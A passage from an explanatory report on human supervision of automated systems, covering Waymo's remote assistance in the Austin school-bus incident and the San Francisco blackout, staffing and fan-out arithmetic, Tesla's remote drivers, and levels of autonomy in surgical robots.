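The window probably doesn't account for all of Tesla's claimed advantage. Erasing a claim that Full Self-Driving is seven times safer than human driving would require six times as many crashes between five and 30 seconds after disengagement as there were up to the five-second mark. The senators' other objections may matter more. They say that Tesla compares its new cars with the entire American fleet, much of which is older, and that it compares different kinds of crashes.

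## The Austin school bus: a remote assistant gives the wrong answer

George McGee and Rafaela Vasquez each had to spot a hazard themselves. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, detected the hazard, a school bus, and stopped. It sent a question about the bus to a remote assistant in Michigan, who gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while it was picking up children.

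### What happened on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal crash investigators at the NTSB, draws on video of the incident. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way and a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms (folding stop signs on the driver's side) were out. The Waymo car was coming the other way with nobody inside. Texas law required it to stop, and it was the first vehicle to do so.

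Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance staff a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car and then the car behind it drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In its account, the agency establishes that the answer was wrong and that the car moved off after receiving it, but doesn't say what the assistant saw, how long the assistant looked, why the car asked, or why it accepted the answer. A Reuters story in The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), reported that the passing cars had prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

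The NTSB had not determined that human error led to the illegal passing, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) two days after the agency published its account. The assistant did make an error, but other Waymo cars had driven past school buses that autumn because of a software fault, so this one might have done the same without the assistant's "No".

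### How a car asks for help

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Ed Markey that its remote assistance staff help a truck much as a dispatcher helps a human driver. Waymo described its own remote assistance process in a letter to Markey and in *Fleet response* (2024), an explanation for the public. Waymo's process has five steps, each of which can fail.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
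|---|---|---|
| Doubt | The software registers that a situation is ambiguous | The software is confidently wrong and sends no question |
| Question | A prompt goes to an assistant certified for that type of request | The wording is unclear or leaves out something important |
| Video | The assistant watches live feeds from the car's cameras, with the option to rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car detects | Something blocks the view, or the picture is unclear or out of date |
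| Answer | The assistant replies within seconds | The assistant misreads the scene or enters the wrong reply |
| Check | The software weighs the answer against its own sensors and decides whether to move | The sensors can't settle the matter, which is why the car asked |

The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could have applied to either one. The prompt also covered only these facts, not whether the car should go, so the assistant may not have thought about what the car would do after a "No."

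The assistant's view may also have been poor. The first three cars to pass used the lane between the Waymo car and the bus, and they could have hidden the stop arms for a moment. Rewinding the video would have helped, if the assistant took the time. The 3D picture is less useful as a check because it shows what the car has detected, so if the software missed the stop arms, the picture may be missing them too. The Patriot crews had the same problem with their display, although Waymo's assistants also have ordinary video.

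Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. Both are reasonable measures, but measuring handling time encourages quick replies, and a child crossing the road is safer if the assistant takes ten more seconds.

The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits for a response. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the great majority of its requests before anyone answers. As a precaution, it also sends some requests when it could confidently proceed without help.

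### Can the car reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies Markey questioned assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made the broadest promise, saying its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said more narrowly that its system can reject suggestions and "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe".

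The Austin assistant gave the car a false answer to a factual question rather than suggesting a path. As an example of a car refusing a suggestion, Waymo describes one that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. A car can check for that with its own sensors, whatever the assistant says. Motional, another robotaxi company, gives the similar example of an object in the planned path.

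The law makes drivers wait for a stopped school bus even when the road beside it is empty, because a child might step out. A system that checks only for imminent collisions could find the way clear and drive past the stop arms while working as designed. Waymo might then be right that its cars refuse paths that lead to a collision, but this would be much less reassuring than it sounds. If the check was supposed to cover the stop arms, it failed. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

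Either way, Zoox's version of the claim is too strong to apply to every question. A vehicle sends a question because it can't determine with confidence what is happening, so it can't reliably reject an answer that conflicts with reality.

The car can still treat the answer as evidence without obeying it. As an invented example, suppose the car estimates from its sensor data a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, 900 buses have active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. Assistants correctly answer "No" for 98 of the 100 buses without active signals. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, or about 16%.

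If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. One "No" is not enough, since it would leave a 2% chance even if the sensors' initial estimate had been 50%. Two "No" answers from different assistants would lower the chance from the original 90% to about 0.4% if the assistants made their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same blocked view do not.

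For questions like this one, the car can accept a "Yes" immediately, because the worst result is a short delay, but it should need more than a single "No" before it moves. Waymo does not explain in its letter how the software weighs an answer.

In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit covered training, procedures and whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving. The letter includes no audit findings on how often assistants are wrong.

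### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, three weeks after the Austin incident. At the end of March he accused them of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal officials to investigate, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office published his findings in the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

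Every company refused to disclose how often its staff help its vehicles. Waymo argued that people would learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests, since most requests resolve themselves, and that the figures were trade secrets. The first point is fair, but Waymo could publish the number of answers its cars act on and the share that turn out to be wrong. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the Austin answer was one mistake in a thousand or one in a million. Five weeks after its car passed the bus, Waymo also declined to answer Markey's question about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part.

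Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of the 70 or so on duty at any time worked in the Philippines and needed a driving licence valid there, not an American one. Markey called this an unprecedented risk. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants on local road rules, tests them on each type of request and leaves the most complex work to a team in the United States. The Austin incident is poor evidence for Markey's concern, because the assistant involved was in Michigan. Markey asks in his report whether that assistant had a US licence, but a missing licence seems unlikely to explain a failure to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing.

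The companies also gave Markey's office very different figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not reported |
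| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Waymo's figures are medians, and the company's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares them to the blink of an eye.

### Why delay matters less for advice

A car at 35 mph travels nearly 13 feet in 250 milliseconds. If a child runs into the road and the video and control signals are each delayed that long, the car covers 13 feet before the remote driver sees the child and another 13 before the command to brake arrives, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Steering is also harder because the driver is always correcting for where the car was a moment ago. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

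Because a stopped car covers no distance while it waits for advice, the delay matters only if the scene changes before the reply arrives. A pedestrian might step in front of the car, for example, but the car's own sensors are well suited to detecting that. The assistant also takes seconds to look and respond, so another quarter of a second makes little difference. Markey's report acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

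It nevertheless raises the possibility that an outdated picture misled the Austin assistant. This is unlikely. The bus had its signals on long enough for four cars to pass before the answer came, so even a picture a second or two old would probably have shown the signals.

Markey's point about lost connections is better. Several companies said their vehicles would pull over or stop safely if the connection failed, but Markey objects that this assumes a vehicle can do so without help. Cruise's robotaxi was pulling over when it dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco.

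Markey's office announced that he planned to introduce a bill that would set standards for the location, qualifications and latency of remote staff and require reports on their work.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may drive a robotaxi as a last resort. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and the software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

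Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the first three of Tesla's five reported crashes under remote control, drawing on the company's own filings:

| Date and place | What the operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
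| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

In the first two crashes, an employee inside the car had asked for help. In Houston, the car was stuck at a dead end. All three operators stayed below the 10 mph limit, which kept the impacts slow.

Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but only crashes get into those reports, so the three failures could be out of 30 interventions or 30,000. The crashes do show that a remote driver has a different kind of responsibility from a remote assistant. The driver in Houston steered the car into the stump, whereas the assistant in Novi sent a reply and Waymo's software decided to move.

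Waymo's approach avoids the risks of driving over a mobile network, but it makes mistakes harder to attribute. Tesla recorded the operator in Houston as a remote driver in its federal filing, but if a Waymo car acts on a bad answer, the company can say that the person only gave advice and that the car acted on wrong information.

### The recall and the second probe

The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was already investigating Waymo when the remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

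Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, it widely deployed software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars over the air between 5 and 17 November, so none had to go to a garage. It filed the recall on 10 December as a formal report of that repair.

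Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations since term began on 19 August. At least seven of those therefore fall outside Waymo's explanation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued and that the district had counted 23 by late January.

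The mistake on 12 January happened in a different way, at least in part, because the car waited for an answer before it went. If the update made cars wait where they once drove on, it may also have made them send more questions to remote assistants. This is conjecture, but it shows why a company that repairs its software should also retest the assistants who answer those questions.

The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

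On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that a query is not a finding of fault.

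Both statements can be true if the later violations were concentrated between November and March. Waymo's statement is encouraging but incomplete, because the period includes the summer holiday and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Austin's school buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

### How safe are Waymo's cars overall?

Waymo's general crash record is good. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo also reports that the school-bus fault has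 caused no collisions.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, as five did on East Oltorf Street that morning. By the time the district had recorded 19 Waymo violations, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's share was about one in 350.

That figure has to be compared with Waymo's share of Austin's traffic, which was also small. Waymo's cars did better than other vehicles only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. Waymo says it is confident its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Koopman does not show the calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School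 Bus Incidents*, and Waymo has not published the number of encounters with stopped buses, which would settle the question.

A fleet can have a low overall crash rate despite a serious weakness around school buses, because it rarely encounters them and most violations hurt nobody. Koopman adds that if a software release introduced the problem, the millions of safe miles before it are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. A parent in Austin could reasonably prefer a Waymo to an average driver on most streets and still want it kept away from school bus stops.

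Remote assistants also do safety work that seldom makes the news. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Who has answered for the mistake

So far, officials have directed their actions at the company. Austin mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, Waymo LLC, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. NHTSA's investigations concern Waymo's software. The NTSB lists the school district and Waymo as parties to its investigation and does not name the assistant.

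Waymo has faced only mild consequences. Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, while Texas and Georgia had taken no visible action against the company. He suggests a points system for automated vehicles that would force them off the road, or away from school buses, after repeated violations.

It is not publicly known whether Waymo disciplined the assistant. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it "imposes instant decertification for mistakes" and requires retraining before an assistant returns to work. If Waymo applied that rule, the assistant in Novi lost their certification at least temporarily.

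Instant decertification is a sensible precaution if the assistant misunderstood the task. It is less convincing as a general response to errors, because staff who expect it have a reason not to report near misses. Aurora says it investigates how errors happen and may change its tools or procedures as a result. For the Austin error, that would mean examining the double-barrelled prompt and the software that let a one-word answer release the car, as well as the assistant who gave the answer.

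## The San Francisco blackout: how many robots one person can supervise

On 20 December 2025, about three weeks before a Waymo assistant misread the school bus in Austin, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than the company's assistants could answer them, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited for replies.

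### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they don't move until they get an answer. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had handled the first dark signals from noon onwards. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed.

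San Francisco's account of the effects is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The San Francisco Chronicle later obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, and Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reprints its story. Together with Waymo's filing, they give this sequence:

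| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
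| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher calling about the same car is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

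City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also taking about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to report everything, and that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout.

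Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. It released the number after first claiming it was confidential. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so some stalled more than once. In more than 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people retrieved the car in the other 60 or so. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. The length of a stop matters most to an ambulance crew waiting behind the car, but Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

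### Neglect time and interaction time

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively at once the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed in 2003 that it depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others, so

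fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help gives a fan-out of 10.

This assumes that the robots take turns, each needing help just as the person finishes with the last one. Real robots sometimes need help together, and then some have to wait. Mary Cummings, the engineer who later testified against Tesla in the Key Largo case, and Paul Mitchell added the average waiting time (WT) in 2008:

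fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each robot in the example also waits one minute, its fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. The formula treats a robot's wait as time the person spends on it, so the estimate is conservative. The formula is also harder to apply than it looks, because adding robots makes the waits longer.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with people supervising simulated drones. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by up to 67%. Most of the lost time came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even with a highly automated system, where operators dealt only with exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. If a Waymo car detects that it is stuck, it requests help, so an assistant does not have to notice the problem. The main source of delay is then the queue.

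Waits can grow long well before assistants are busy all the time. Suppose that requests reach a single assistant at random and each takes 30 seconds to handle. A car waits 15 seconds on average if the assistant is busy half the time, and two minutes and 15 seconds if the assistant is busy 90% of the time. With 70 assistants sharing one queue, each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about a second, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. Waymo runs its assistants as a shared pool, so there is good reason to think it can manage with few of them on an ordinary day.

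More recent work has tested much larger numbers of robots. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied a commander directing a mixed swarm of ground and air robots at a US Army training site. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions still succeeded. The commander could give one order to a whole group of robots, whereas a Waymo assistant answers one car at a time. Fan-out therefore depends on both how quickly a person can make a decision and how many robots that decision covers.

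### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. A ratio set by regulators is weak evidence of how many cars a person could handle, and neither ratio measures how busy the staff are.

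To work that out, we would need to know how often the cars ask for help, which no company disclosed to Senator Markey. We therefore invented the request rates in this table, along with the 30 seconds we assume an assistant spends on each request. At that speed one assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, and 70 can answer 8,400.

| Requests per car per hour | Requests per hour from 3,000 cars | Assistants needed | Growth in backlog with 70 assistants |
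|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | None |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 | None, but nobody has a moment to spare |
| 4 | 12,000 | 100 | 3,600 an hour |

The basic fan-out formula gives the same answers. A car that requests help once an hour runs alone for 59.5 minutes and needs help for half a minute, so its fan-out is 120, and 3,000 cars need 25 assistants. At four requests an hour, the fan-out falls to 30, well below the 43 cars per assistant.

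In the last row, the backlog grows by 60 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, a new request would wait more than eight minutes for an answer, and after an hour, about 26 minutes. In the real system, some of the 3,000 cars are parked at any moment, and the 70 assistants include a specialist team for crashes and emergencies. The cars also resolve most of their requests before anyone replies, but a car that requires confirmation at a dark signal has to wait for a reply.

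### When every car has the same question

At one request per car per hour, 70 assistants seem far more than enough. If the cars get confused for unrelated reasons, the hourly total will typically differ from 3,000 requests by only about 55, and it will practically never reach 8,400. Someone who planned staffing from months of such data might reasonably conclude that Waymo could cut its team in half.

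A blackout breaks that calculation's assumption that cars need help independently of one another. One substation fire caused the same problem for hundreds of them at once. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected trips to make sure it has enough staff. This should work well for a Friday evening rush, but an average over ordinary Fridays can't predict how many requests will come in during a blackout.

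Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, noticed in his commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stuck robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. A slow answer to one car can therefore cause the cars behind it to ask for help too. The third car in a line can't move until someone has freed the first, so an assistant who takes requests in the order they arrive may do a lot of work without moving any traffic. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

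Waymo's figures give this suggestion some support. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's public explanation three days after the blackout, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo says the cars asked assistants about these signals only occasionally. If they had asked about all 7,000, at 30 seconds each, the requests would have taken about 58 hours of work. Seventy assistants could finish that in 50 minutes, and the crossings took place over many hours.

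So either the assistants took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 of them were free to answer, or the cars sent many requests that did not end in a crossing. All three are plausible. An intersection whose traffic lights are out is harder to judge than an ordinary one, the assistants had other cities to serve, and Waymo matches each request to someone certified for it. The figure of 70 also dates from two months later. But the number of assistants seems unlikely to have been the whole problem, though some members of the city's Board of Supervisors saw it that way at a hearing in March 2026.

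### A failure of management

Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's record around school buses, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

Managers could have acted on earlier signs of trouble. On 8 June 2025, during another city emergency, dispatchers called the first responder hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. On the day of the blackout, Waymo knew by 3 p.m. that the power failure had reached its facilities, but it kept taking passengers for almost three more hours.

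Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said at the March hearing that the company did not stop at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is a fair reason to finish trips already under way, especially with some train stations closed, but not to accept new ones. The Voice also reported that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic, so Waymo may have been waiting for a repair that it expected at any moment.

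Cooper said that Waymo "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening." That statement applies more clearly to the unanswered hotline than to the stalled cars. In January, Waymo had told the utilities commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking.

Koopman's diagnosis of the backlog is convincing, but I think it places too little blame on the software's design. Designers made the cars wait for confirmation even where waiting blocks the road. Smith says a vehicle that pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it needs a person to resolve the situation. A Level 4 vehicle should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stopped state that keeps the chance of a crash low, without help. Smith has been pressing SAE to set a minimum standard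 for that condition.

### Fewer questions, more people or better places to stop

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, saying that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. Like the swarm commander's order to a group, one decision replaces hundreds of individual answers. If this removed three-quarters of the requests in the overloaded example, the number of assistants needed would fall from 100 to 25.

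The remedy also removes a check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and no longer needs them. That may be right, but the company has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait at a dark signal when it would otherwise have gone. If this almost never happened, the confirmations only caused delay, but if it happened once in a hundred times, removing them would matter a great deal over 7,000 crossings. The remedy also covers only blackouts, and a different emergency may raise a question that nobody has answered in advance.

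Extra staff could help with any question, but they would have to get to their screens quickly. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the example with four requests an hour, 30 extra assistants who arrived after an hour would stop the backlog growing, but the 3,600 requests already in it would remain. Keeping the 30 on duty all year would avoid this, but the company would be paying them to do very little on most days. In KQED's report on the hearing, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Jain describes systems that add assistants as demand rises, but Cooper could not say how many people the company had added for surges.

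Suspending service early reduces demand before the queue forms. Waymo has set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so managers should find out sooner. Timing matters because a suspended robotaxi still has to get off the street, and may have to cross several dark intersections on its way to a depot. That is probably one reason the city's reports peaked after 5:55 p.m. Some early suspensions will strand passengers unnecessarily, but the company can reverse a suspension within minutes, whereas clearing the cars in December took hours.

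Waiting would do less harm if the cars had safe places to stop. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless trucks should still be safe if nobody answers it, for example because it pulls off the freeway. A car that waits at the kerb may annoy its passenger, but an ambulance can get past. Pulling over is harder in San Francisco than on a Texas freeway, because a car at the front of a queue may have no free kerb within reach, and several hundred cars looking for one at once would soon fill the good spots. Waymo would have to plan where its cars should go, and some would need to pull over before reaching the intersection that confuses them.

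The four remedies differ most if the phone network fails along with the power, a possibility Smith raises. Assistants could not help then, however many there were, and a central order to suspend service or treat the area as blacked out might not reach the cars. Each car could do only what it can do alone. This makes safe stopping the most important remedy for a city that expects a major earthquake, although cutting unnecessary questions would cost less and would have done more good in December.

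Koopman and Cummings both think companies should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. SFMTA similarly asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. Tying requirements to fleet size seems right, because the same fault can strand ten times as many cars in a fleet ten times larger, while ambulances still have the same streets to use.

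San Francisco has little power to impose such requirements because state agencies regulate robotaxis. Starting in July 2026, a California law required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That month, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported.

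## Surgical robots: what the surgeon controls and answers for

A surgeon supervises one robot at a time and usually works in the same room, so there is no queue like the one that stranded Waymo's cars. The term "robotic surgery" covers very different machines, which give the surgeon different amounts of control.

A surgeon using Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot works hand controls at a console, and the robot copies the movements inside the patient. Navigation software only displays the position of the surgeon's instrument on a scan of the patient, which helps when bone or tissue hides what lies ahead. Other machines carry out steps themselves, such as milling bone for a new knee, while the surgeon watches.

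| Arrangement | Who moves the instrument | How the surgeon can notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| The robot copies the surgeon's hands | The surgeon | The instrument does something the hands did not |
| Software shows where the instrument is | The surgeon | The screen disagrees with anatomy the surgeon can see or touch |
| The robot carries out a step | The robot | The robot visibly does the wrong thing |

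Navigation software has no physical control, but it may be the hardest of these to supervise. A surgeon can see a robot reaching for the wrong tube, but can't tell by looking that a marker is a few millimetres from the instrument's true position.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

In the most recent count, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 2023. They found 49 surgical robots and sorted them into five levels, which are separate from SAE's levels for cars:

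| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the particular patient | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4 and 5 | Decides more for itself, up to full autonomy | 0 | None |

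Some researchers rate the autonomy of surgical robots on a six-level scale that starts at 0, for no autonomy. Researchers disagree about where existing machines belong. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the machine makes the whole cut once the surgeon has approved the settings. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan, and on their scale a laser following a preset sequence would probably rank no higher than Level 2. Since 2015, the FDA has promoted the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that none of the robots it has cleared are autonomous. On that view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the operation.

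Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features described in their FDA submissions. Most robots that act alone in operating rooms are therefore following a program, and the surgeon can review the plan before the robot starts. Reviewing the plan beforehand is harder when the robot selects its next step during the operation.

### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot

SRT-H, a robot of that kind developed at Johns Hopkins University, learned by imitating recordings of people operating a da Vinci. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. The organs were outside the animals' bodies.

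The robot performed one phase of a gallbladder removal, in which a surgeon seals and cuts the duct that carries bile and the artery beside it. The phase has 17 tasks: the robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each tube, cuts each tube, and returns its arm to a starting position after every clip or cut.

*SRT-H* (2025) uses two models to control a surgical robot. Every three seconds, a planner processes recent images from the camera inside the surgical area and gives an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". If something looks wrong, it gives a correction instead, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The second model turns the words into about two seconds of movement. The team's website shows the robot recovering after it missed a grasp, overshot a tube and tried to clip both tubes at once.

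*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports that the planner was 95% accurate at judging whether a correction was needed and 70% accurate at choosing which one. At 20 judgements a minute, a planner with 95% accuracy makes about one wrong judgement every minute. The robot could still succeed because most errors are harmless if the planner checks again three seconds later, but it can't undo an error made during a cut.

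People can also correct the robot by speaking to it. The Robot Report gives the examples "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left". This suits a robot that already takes instructions in words. However, nobody intervened in the eight successful operations, so they don't show how well spoken correction works as a safeguard. Speech would also be too slow for a surgeon who sees the scissors closing on the wrong tube.

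People still did a good deal of the work. The robot paused for them to load clips and change tools. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prepared the 34 gallbladders used for training. People first cleared away tissue until both tubes were visible, and the team left out about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A surgeon's judgement matters a lot when working out which tube is which in an unusual patient, and the training data contained few such cases.

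Eight successes are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. Long procedures make high reliability difficult. If each of the 17 tasks independently succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete them all only 84% of the time. In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer.

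### From pig organs to live animals

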